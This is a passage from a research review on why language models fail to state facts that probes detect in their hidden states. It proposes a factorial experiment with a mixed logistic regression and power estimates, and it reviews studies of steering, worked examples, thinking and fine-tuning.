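Like post-training, any of the four changes can affect the probe's score as well as the model's. If the recall aid in the 30-point example also raised the probe from 70% to 76%, it would close only 9 points of the gap instead of 15. A change's Shapley share of the reduction in the gap equals its share of the model's gain minus its share of the probe's gain, so researchers can calculate the two shares separately and then subtract.

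A probe trained in one cell may also fail in another because the information is encoded differently there, even though none of it is lost. The simplest case is steering at the layer that the probe reads. Adding a direction *d* at strength *m* to every hidden state changes all the scores of a linear probe with weights *w* by the same amount, *m*(*w* · *d*). The ranking of the answers stays the same, but a probe that keeps its old threshold may now classify all of them as true.

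A prompt can change the direction a model uses to represent truth. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained truth probes on the same tasks with and without an instruction to judge whether a statement was correct. For factual recall, the two probes' directions were almost at right angles in the early and middle layers, and in some layers a probe trained on one kind of prompt did much worse on the other. If an author framing changed the direction in this way, a probe that wasn't refitted would do worse, and the framing would appear to have destroyed the model's knowledge and closed the gap.

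Sturgeon and colleagues tested their truth probe, trained on plain text, on statements in chat format. In Llama 3.3 70B, it still ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUC of 0.92, but it was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. Its offset also shifted, so they reported differences between scores instead of the scores themselves. Choosing another layer does not always correct the ranking. Lampinen and colleagues found that a conversation had reversed a probe's ranking of answers about the conversation's topic. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could read factuality at all, and persisted in the later layers.

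In each cell, researchers should train a new probe on the same labelled questions, test it on different ones, and choose the layer again. They should fit the output correction on the same labels, so that the probe has no training advantage. Running the original probe in every cell is also useful. If the new probe does well and the old one fails, the change has moved the information without removing it. If both fail, the information has probably gone, or at least a linear probe can no longer read it.

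Refitting the probe is a problem in the cells with thinking, because the model has often written down its conclusion by the end of its thinking text, and a new probe can score well just by detecting that written conclusion. A classifier trained only on the text, like the one Villuri and colleagues trained on visible features, would show how much of the probe's score comes from this.

### The statistical model

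A mixed logistic regression can put all the answers into one analysis. Let *p* be the chance that the model answers question *q* correctly in a given cell:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *β*₀ + Σ *β*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + Σ *β*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ*x*ⱼ + *u*(*q*)

Each *x*ᵢ is 1 if change *i* is on and 0 if it is off. The first sum has four terms, one for each change, and the second has six, one for each pair. Three-way and four-way terms would add five more. The last term, *u*(*q*), is the ease of question *q*, which the analysis treats as a random draw from a bell curve centred on zero. This term makes the regression "mixed". It is needed because the same question appears in every cell, and an easy question will tend to be answered correctly in all of them.

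If we ignore differences between questions, the 30-point example gives *β*₀ = −0.41 and coefficients of 0.49 for the output fix, 0.61 for the recall aid and −0.36 for their interaction. Adding all four gives 0.32, which converts to 58%. A second regression on the probe's answers would show how the changes affect the probe.

*Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* fits a smaller regression of this kind, with two changes, their interaction, and a random term for each model instead of each question. An and colleagues leave out the random term and widen their margins of error to allow for repeated questions. Either approach would work for one model. With several models or several kinds of fact, the regression should also let the effect of each change vary between them. Otherwise, a single coefficient for author framing would average its effect on misconceptions, where it may help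 a great deal, with its effect on obscure facts, where it may do nothing.

What the coefficients mean depends on how the changes are coded. If off and on are coded as 0 and 1, the coefficient for thinking is its effect when the other three changes are off. If they are coded as −1 and +1, as An and colleagues do, the coefficient is half the average effect of switching thinking on, taken over all settings of the other three.

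Averages like this can be badly misleading when one change depends on another. *Seeing the Hivemind* (Khan and Wester, 2026) tested every combination of three changes to how a model chooses its words. One, contrastive decoding, subtracts a smaller model's scores from a larger model's. Alone, it raised perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, from 4.5 to about 54,000, which means the output was gibberish. With all three changes on, including controls to keep the text fluent, perplexity was 71 on creative writing. On average, contrastive decoding lowered the log-probability of each token by 6.03. By a rough calculation, this combines a fall of about 9.4 without the fluency controls and 2.5 with them, so it describes neither case. Researchers should report all 16 cell scores, not only the coefficients.

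### How precisely the shares can be known

Interactions are harder to measure than separate effects because they combine the errors of more cells. Near 50% accuracy, the standard error of a cell with 1,000 independent answers is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000), or 1.6 points. A two-way interaction combines four cells, so its standard error is twice as large, 3.2 points. Its 95% margin of error is about ±6 points. The interaction of −9 points in the example would be clearly different from zero, but one of −4 points would not.

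| Quantity | Cells it uses | 95% margin with 1,000 independent answers per cell |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of one change, others off | 2 | ±4.4 points |
| Two-way interaction, others off | 4 | ±6.2 points |
| Difference in a two-way interaction between the base and post-trained models | 8 | ±8.8 points |
| Four-way interaction | 16 | ±12.4 points |

Halving any of these margins takes four times as many answers. The Shapley shares in the two-fix example are more precise, at about ±3.1 points each, because they average two gains instead of subtracting one from the other. Researchers could therefore estimate the shares fairly well without knowing whether the causes overlap, reinforce each other or act independently.

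Medical trials that test two treatments at once are often too small to detect interactions between them. Walter and Belo cite a review of 44 such trials, in which 82% of the research teams chose the design mainly to save participants and 18% mainly to study interactions. The design saves participants because each one provides information about both treatments. The effect of one treatment also changes how easily a trial can detect the other. If thinking takes a model from 50% to 95%, a threshold fix can add at most 5 percentage points, and an experiment that seemed large enough when it was planned may miss the benefit. Questions that the original model answers correctly about half of the time or less leave more room for improvement.

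With six pairs of changes and two versions of the model, some interactions will also look real by chance. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, for example, steering at one strength seemed to have nonzero effects in both directions when each was tested alone, but neither effect was significant after correcting for the number of tests. Choosing in advance the two or three interactions that matter most would reduce the problem. The interaction between thinking and the decoding rule would be an obvious choice, because recall failure and loss at the output step are the two causes most likely to act in sequence.

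Using the same questions in every cell makes the estimates more precise, because differences in difficulty cancel out. The gain is larger when answers agree more closely between cells. If the correlation between any two cells is 0.5, the margin for a two-way interaction falls from 6.2 to 4.4 points. In the overlapping example, where nine questions in 100 have two remedies and no answers are lost, it falls to about 1.8. Remedies that disrupt many right answers would reduce the margin less.

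Researchers can also run a half-fraction, which uses only the eight cells in which an even number of changes is on, such as none, thinking with steering, or all four. This halves the computing time, most of which goes to the cells with thinking. But it would defeat the purpose of the experiment, because each two-way interaction would be impossible to tell apart from another. For instance, the interaction between the decoding rule and steering could not be separated from the one between author framing and thinking.

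A better way to reduce the number of answers needed per question is to assign each question at random to either the eight cells with an even number of changes on or the eight with an odd number. All 16 cells still receive answers, and each question appears in half of them. Differences between the two groups of questions affect only the estimate of the four-way interaction, which the experiment could not have measured well anyway. With the same 16,000 answers, researchers could use 2,000 questions instead of 1,000, so the results would depend less on which questions they chose.

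## What happened when decoding changes, steering and prompting were tried alone and together?

No published study appears to have run all 16 combinations on one set of questions. Researchers have tested the changes one at a time or crossed two of them. An intervention often acts on a different cause from the one it seems to target.

### Worked examples that move the threshold

Villuri and colleagues predicted that worked examples would mostly move the decision threshold on their YES/NO logic test. They put four examples from two of the 30 proof structures before each question and tested Qwen3-0.6B on the other 28 structures. They recorded the YES–NO margin on each of the 1,120 trials with and without the examples.

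| Measure | No examples | Four examples |
|---|---|---|
| Average offset of the margin from the threshold | +4.64 standard deviations | +0.01 |
| Margins on the YES side | 100% | 52.2% |
| Margin AUC | 0.880 | 0.893 |
| Accuracy | 50.0% | 81.9% |

The examples centred the margins on the threshold but barely changed how well the margins ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones. The two sets of margins had a rank correlation of 0.79, so the examples reordered some trials, but this did little to improve accuracy.

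The examples raised accuracy about as much as fitting one new threshold, which gave 81.0%. If both fixes repair the same fault, combining them should add almost nothing. Villuri and colleagues did not report the combination, but the margins were already at the threshold once the examples were added. If both together gave 82%, the interaction would be about −31 points, close to the purely redundant case.

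Letting the model reason for up to 2,048 tokens raised accuracy to 90.2%, about nine points higher than the new threshold did. The prompt contains all the premises, so this gain probably comes from extra computation rather than recalling stored facts. The probe scored about the same, 89.8%, before any reasoning. This similarity doesn't prove that reasoning lets the model state what the probe had detected, because the two could still disagree on up to a fifth of the trials.

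### Steering a model that misses medical hazards

*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested steering on 400 medical cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. Qwen 2.5 7B had to assess each case and recommend what to do. A program counted a hazard as detected if the reply contained a listed phrase, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor". By this count the model detected 65 hazards and missed 79.

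A probe on the model's hidden states separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues subtract the model's 45.1% detection rate from this figure and report a gap of 53 percentage points, but an AUC and a detection rate measure different things.

The high AUC is also weak evidence that the model had identified the dangerous cases. The probe already reached 0.964 at layer 0, before the model had done much processing, so word choice alone was probably enough to identify most of the hazards. The source of a case was predictive too, since 132 of the 200 cases written by a doctor contained a hazard, compared with 12 of the 200 real patient messages. A classifier that detected only the source would have an AUC of about 0.83.

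To steer the model, the researchers subtracted the average hidden state for missed hazards from the average for detected ones and added the resulting direction at layer 23. They compared it with a random direction:

| Strength | Direction | Misses corrected (of 79) | Detections lost (of 65) | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | learned | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | random | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| 5 | learned | – | – | +10 |
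| 5 | random | 3 | 9 | −6 |
| 10 | learned | 19 | 4 | +15 |
| 10 | random | not run | not run | – |

The learned direction did no better than the random one at strength 1 but much better at strength 5, which suggests a real effect. The best result, at strength 10, has no control because the team ran out of computing time.

These counts cover only the hazards. The steering direction points from missed hazards towards detected ones, so it could make the model recommend urgent action more readily in every case. That threshold shift would also produce more false alarms among the 256 harmless cases. Without a count of those false alarms, the 19 corrections don't show that steering helped the model use what the probe detected.

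Some of the 79 misses were scoring errors, because the original phrase list didn't cover advice such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a refined list, 105 hazards counted as detected instead of 65, with no change to the model. Rescoring therefore recovered 40 hazards, compared with a net 15 from the best steering. Some of the steering corrections may also have changed only the wording of advice that was already right.

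Basu and colleagues tried the same thing on Steerling-8B, a model whose computation passes through named medical concepts. Setting the concepts linked to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses and lost 25 of 47 detections. Setting random concepts corrected 26 misses and lost 29 detections, so the corrections look like a side effect of disturbing the model.

In a third test, on Qwen, they changed features found by a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits hidden states into thousands of components. No output changed, even when they changed random features. They suggest that later layers compensated. But the method also replaces the hidden state with an approximate copy, which would normally alter at least a few replies, so the intervention may not have reached the model.

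### What a steering result can show

Failing to steer a model doesn't show that it lacks the information. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a linear direction perfectly separated true cases from false ones. Adding that direction at up to 8.6% of the typical size of a hidden state had no consistent effect on how often the model answered truthfully. Either the model didn't use the direction or the push was too small.

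In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied 36 sets of questions about assistant behaviour and personality. Steering worked more reliably when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering direction. Steering can therefore work poorly because no single direction captures the behaviour well.

Successful steering is also hard to interpret. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested two steering vectors chosen because they worked well, one in a Qwen model and one in a Llama model. The vectors were 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the change that a correct prompt produced in the hidden state. When scaled down to the size of that change, they had little effect, so their success is weak evidence about what caused the original errors.

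### Inference-time intervention

The best-known attempt to close the gap by steering is inference-time intervention, which Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) tested on LLaMA-7B in *Inference-Time Intervention*. They turned TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, some with true answers and some with false ones, and trained a probe on each attention head's output at the last token of the answer. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time.

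Li and colleagues reported a 40-percentage-point gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's accuracy in writing its own answers. The probe's task was easier because it involved classifying supplied answers as true or false, and always guessing "false" would be right about 56% of the time because most answers in the data are false.

The method adds a fixed push to the heads whose probes did best. Leaving out the layer's feed-forward step, the hidden state *x* becomes

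*x*′ = *x* + Σ *Q*ₕ(Att(*P*ₕ*x*) + *α* · *σ*ₕ · *θ*ₕ),

where the sum runs over the heads in the layer. For each head *h*, *P*ₕ converts the hidden state into a shorter list of numbers, Att brings in information from earlier positions, and *Q*ₕ converts the result back. The method adds the last term. The direction *θ*ₕ points towards true answers, *σ*ₕ is how much the head's output normally varies along that direction, and *α* is the steering strength. If *σ*ₕ is 0.2 and *α* is 15, the head's output moves 3 units towards "true". For heads that the researchers don't steer, *θ*ₕ is zero. The model applies the push at every token it writes.

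The added term is the same for every question. Li and colleagues point out that a developer could therefore store it in the model's weights as a constant. It is still more flexible than a constant added to the output scores, because the later layers can turn it into different effects on different questions.

They scored written answers by multiplying the percentage that were truthful by the percentage that were informative, so that a model can't do well by always replying "I have no comment". They also tried several directions, choosing the best strength for each:

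| Direction | Score |
|---|---|
| No steering | 30.5% |
| Random | 31.2% |
| The probe's weights | 34.8% |
| From the average false answer to the average true one | 42.3% |

The random control rules out the possibility that any disturbance to the model helps. The last two rows show that the direction along which a probe best separates true from false answers was not the best one for changing what the model wrote. A probe's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much steering can recover.

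Steering in the same direction also improved accuracy slightly on other questions. When LLaMA-7B chose between the right answer and a plausible false one, its accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. The method is still a common baseline. *IDEEA* (2026), which chooses its steering direction according to the input, compares itself with it on TruthfulQA.

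### Steering with examples and with instruction tuning

Li and colleagues also combined steering with two other changes. One was few-shot prompting, which puts worked examples in the prompt. The other was instruction tuning, a form of post-training on examples of instructions and good responses. They used Alpaca and Vicuna, two assistants that other developers had made from LLaMA-7B. The interactions below are calculated from their scores, in percentage points:

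| Change combined with steering | Neither | Steering alone | Other change alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few-shot prompt | 30.5 | 43.5 | 49.5 | 51.4 | −11.1 |
| Instruction tuning (Alpaca) | 30.5 | 42.3 | 32.5 | 65.1 | +20.8 |
| Instruction tuning (Vicuna) | 30.5 | 42.3 | 51.5 | 74.0 | +10.7 |

Steering alone scores differently in the first row because the few-shot comparison used only 5% of the questions to find the directions.

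Steering added 13 points without worked examples but only 1.9 points with them. The interaction is still negative in log-odds (−0.49), so the 100% ceiling doesn't explain the smaller gain. The examples and the steering directions both came from labelled TruthfulQA questions, and both may have taught the model the same thing about how to answer such questions. The averages can't show whether they corrected answers to the same questions.

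A second score from the same experiment suggests that steering and the few-shot prompt worked differently. When the model had to rank a true answer above several fixed false ones, the few-shot prompt raised accuracy from 25.7% to 32.5%. Steering raised it only to 25.9%, and added nothing when combined with the few-shot prompt. So in this comparison, steering improved the answers the model wrote but hardly improved its ranking of supplied answers.

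The interaction between steering and instruction tuning is positive, also in log-odds (+0.84 for Alpaca and +0.47 for Vicuna). Instruction tuning might make the truth direction more useful, which would fit Du and colleagues' finding that post-training moved true and false statements further apart. But Li and colleagues found new heads and directions for each model. By their measure, steering changed Vicuna's next-token probabilities about five times as much as it changed the base model's, so some of the interaction may come from stronger steering.

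Steering also made Vicuna more evasive. Its share of truthful answers rose from 55.6% to 88.6%, but its share of informative answers, inferred from the scores, fell from about 93% to 84%. The experiment separates the effects of steering and instruction tuning on the output, but it doesn't show whether steering corrected imitation, strengthened a signal that later layers weren't using, or made the model more likely to deny things.

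### When steering and a prompt give the same instruction

*Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* proposes that worked examples act as evidence for a concept, such as a persona, while steering changes the probability the model gives that concept before seeing the examples. In this theory, steering adds the same constant to the log-odds whatever the prompt contains, so the two effects should add in log-odds without an interaction. When both answers are almost equally likely, a slight change in either the prompt or the steering can then make the model switch suddenly.

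Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, provide a larger test, though on following format instructions instead of on truthfulness. A typical instruction tells the model to divide its answer into two sections. In the "prompt" condition, the model read the instruction. In the "steering" condition, it didn't, and the researchers tried to produce the format by steering. One of their methods calculates a different steering strength for each token, and another pushes equally at every token. These are the percentages of instructions that Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed:

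| Steering method | Neither | Steering alone | Prompt alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength varies by token | 11.9 | 62.8 | 72.5 | 89.8 | −33.6 |
| Same strength at every token | 11.9 | 11.6 | 72.5 | 78.9 | +6.7 |

The interaction in the first row is negative because the prompt and the steering both supply an instruction that the model otherwise lacks, and the researchers trained the steering to imitate the prompt's effect. Three other models also show interactions of −28 to −47 points with this method. These interactions remain in log-odds, where the simple additive theory predicts they would disappear. But that theory describes a model's belief in one concept, and following a format may depend on many other things.

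With the simpler method, steering did nothing alone but added 6.4 points when combined with the prompt. So the same model, questions and prompt can give a positive or negative interaction depending on how the researchers steer. An interaction found with only one steering method is therefore weak evidence about two causes inside the model. A result that holds across several methods would be safer.

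Phi-3-mini's replies also became less coherent. On a scale up to 100, a language model rated their coherence at 92.4 with neither change, 84.6 with the prompt, and 82.2 with the prompt and token-specific steering. An experiment on factual answers would need a similar check, since a model that writes badly can answer wrongly for reasons unrelated to recall or truth.

### The same question in 120 forms

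Villuri and colleagues ran the largest combined experiment on the output step. They gave their logic test to five models (three sizes of Qwen3, Phi-3.5-mini and SmolLM2-1.7B) with three phrasings, four pairs of answer labels and two orders of the options, for a total of 120 configurations. The labels were meaningful words such as YES and NO in 90 configurations and arbitrary symbols such as A and B in the other 30.

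Across the 90 configurations with meaningful labels, accuracy fell as the margin's offset grew. The Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders and runs from −1 to 1, was −0.93. When the offset exceeded about two standard deviations, accuracy was at chance regardless of the model's capability.

This result is partly arithmetic. If the margins follow a bell curve and average two standard deviations above the threshold, only about 2.3% of them fall below it, so even a model with a perfect ranking could score at most about 52% on a balanced test. The correlation also pools differences between models with differences between prompts.

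Comparing prompts within each model gives better evidence that wording acts mainly through the threshold. Accuracy varied between prompts two to eight times as much as the margin's AUC did, depending on the model. For Phi-3.5-mini, for example, accuracy ranged from 87% to 92% while the AUC stayed between 0.954 and 0.968. When the researchers fitted one threshold to each configuration and scored it again, the standard deviation of accuracy across prompts fell from 10.7 points to 2.2 in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model.

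This experiment tests prompt wordings with and without a correction to the output threshold, and wording and correction interact strongly. Wording makes a large difference without the correction but only a small one with it. So researchers who change only the prompt can easily mistake a shift in the threshold for an effect of recall or imitation.

The arbitrary labels mark the limit of this explanation. Where they reversed the larger models' rankings, a fitted threshold left accuracy at about 50%.

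The experiment separates a misplaced threshold from a poor ranking better than any other study here, but it doesn't test the other causes. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so recall hardly matters. The wordings don't imply different authors, so the experiment doesn't test imitation. All five models are post-trained, so it can't isolate the effect of post-training.

A prompt can also change several things at once, and *AfriSyCo* (2026) shows how to separate their effects. It tests whether a model gives up a right answer under pressure. Its four prompt conditions use the same 1,415 cases and mention the same wrong answer, but differ in whether they present that answer as correct and whether they ask the model to check. Mentioning the wrong answer therefore can't explain a difference between conditions. Most studies of worked examples lack such a control, so they can't separate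 the effect of the examples' content from that of the format they teach.

### Thinking and training together

In *Decoding Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Fang and Tang (2025) tested base and instruction-tuned models with and without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to reason step by step before answering. They asked each of 3,000 questions seven times, once with greedy decoding and six times with sampling. The models included both versions of Qwen2-0.5B, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-2-7B.

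They report that instruction tuning alone generally lowered performance when the models answered from memory, while chain-of-thought prompting brought moderate improvements and the two together brought substantial gains. If so, the two changes reinforce each other. But they only plot the results on graphs, without stating the figures needed to calculate the size of the interaction.

Their main score also makes the gains hard to interpret. It sorts each question into one of six categories, worth from 6 points for always answering correctly down to 1 point for giving the same wrong answer every time. Seven different wrong answers earn 3 points, so a model that switches to these from repeating one wrong answer gains 2 points without getting anything right. Chain-of-thought similarly raised some base models' category scores while slightly lowering their accuracy.

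Even with a clean score, the design would confound recall with format, because a base model may not have learned to follow a request to reason. The design also has no probe or filler-text control, so the reinforcement could come from better recall, more computation or the instruction-tuned models understanding the prompt.

Gong, Huang and Liang (2025), in *From Parameters to Prompts*, crossed prompting with damage that fine-tuning does. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on facts it already knew and another copy on facts it didn't know. The second copy usually answered test questions less accurately. They then tested both copies again with worked examples in the prompt, with or without written reasoning. These are the results for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, when the researchers stopped training early:

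| Test | Lead of the copy trained on known facts, without examples | With examples |
|---|---|---|
| Entity Questions (simple facts) | 12.05 points | 1.90 points |
| PopQA (simple facts) | 5.53 | −1.05 |
| WikiBios (written biographies) | 2.75 | 3.00 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 2.55 | 12.80 |

On Entity Questions, adding examples to the prompt raised the worse copy's score by 13.3 points, to 41.55%, but the better copy's by only 3.15 points. Training on unfamiliar facts had evidently not erased all the facts the worse copy failed to state. On simple factual questions, a prompt can therefore make up for much of what fine-tuning did to the output.

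The reported narrowing of the gap is probably too large, because Gong and colleagues tried three sets of examples and reported whichever set helped the worse copy most. But this choice is unlikely to account for all of the 10-point change.

On MMLU, the interaction reversed. Examples raised the better copy's score by 30.1 points and the worse copy's by 19.9. Gains that large probably come from the answer format. Without examples, copies of Llama fine-tuned on Entity Questions scored 66% to 67% on a larger set of MMLU questions, while copies fine-tuned on MMLU scored only 35% to 37% on their test. The second group is unlikely to have known only half as much as the first, though the comparison is rough because the tests weren't identical.

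A test with Llama 3.3 70B comes closer to isolating recall. Gong and colleagues took facts that the model could state and inserted stray symbols into the names so that it no longer recognised them. A copy fine-tuned and tested on these garbled questions scored 44.7%, but 84.1% when prompted to remove the symbols and reason step by step. A copy trained and tested on the normal questions rose only from 83.1% to 86.7%. The model was known to have stored the facts, and a prompt was enough to bring them back.

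Testing fine-tuning and prompting together showed that the effect of fine-tuning depends on the prompt, which a comparison of base and post-trained models alone would miss. But the researchers measured only final answers, so their results can't show whether worked examples aided recall, recentred a threshold or restored a format. Distinguishing these would require measuring the margins and using a probe in each condition.

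### Steering facts that a model knows

If steering only strengthens information that a model already holds, it should help more with known facts than with unknown ones. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues tested this in *HACK* (2025) on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They identified facts that a model consistently stated in reply to direct prompts, then collected the errors it made when asked for the same facts with different prompts of equivalent meaning. The comparison group was facts that the model consistently got wrong under direct prompts.

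Steering removed up to 22% of the errors on known facts and less than 8% of those on unknown facts. Of the existing designs, this comes closest to crossing causes, because it tests the same intervention on errors that should have different origins. Even on known facts, at least 78% of the errors remained.

The comparison group mixes missing facts with recall failures, which WikiProfile separates. Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that, at this model size, a good part of the failures in such a group involve encoded facts. If that also holds for these questions, steering does little for recall failure. The errors on known facts have a different origin, since the model did give the answer when asked an ordinary question. They could come from imitation or from the threshold.

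Simhi and colleagues also found that some methods that reduced errors well on average did much worse on confident errors about facts the model knew. Both imitation and a badly misplaced threshold should produce such errors, and their steering test doesn't distinguish between the two causes.

### The missing combinations

For the four changes in the 16-cell experiment, the existing evidence on pairs is thin:

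| Pair of changes | Closest existing test | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Output correction and author framing | Villuri and colleagues crossed a new threshold with prompt wording | The wordings don't imply different authors |
| Steering and author framing | Li and colleagues crossed steering with worked examples | The examples also teach the format and the kind of answer wanted |
| Author framing and thinking | Gong and colleagues used examples with written reasoning | No prompt varies the author alone |
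| Output correction and thinking | None known | Villuri and colleagues tested each separately |
| Output correction and steering | None known | The whole combination |
| Steering and thinking | None known | The whole combination |

Researchers have results for about six of the 16 cells: the starting point, the four single changes, and steering combined with a prompt. This count treats Li and colleagues' worked examples as a rough stand-in for author framing. The results come from different models and questions, so nobody can combine them into one set of shares. Researchers still lack results in the form the experiment needs for the other five pairs, all four combinations of three changes, and the combination of all four.

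Including post-training doubles the number of combinations to test, and studies have combined it with only one other change at a time. Yan and colleagues applied the output correction to base and post-trained models, Li and colleagues steered both kinds, and Fang and Tang asked both to reason. Li and colleagues also trained new probes for each model, but used them to choose which heads to steer. Of the three studies, only Yan and colleagues' compares a probe with the output before and after post-training, which is needed to measure how the probe-generation gap changed.

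The studies differ in their questions as much as in their models. Tests of the output correction mostly use logic puzzles, and the main tests of steering use popular misconceptions. *Inside-Out*, the source of the 40% average gap, asks about obscure facts. On facts like these, separate studies have tried letting the model think before it answers and using a different rule to choose among sampled answers. Steering and author framing seem to be untested on such facts, even one at a time.
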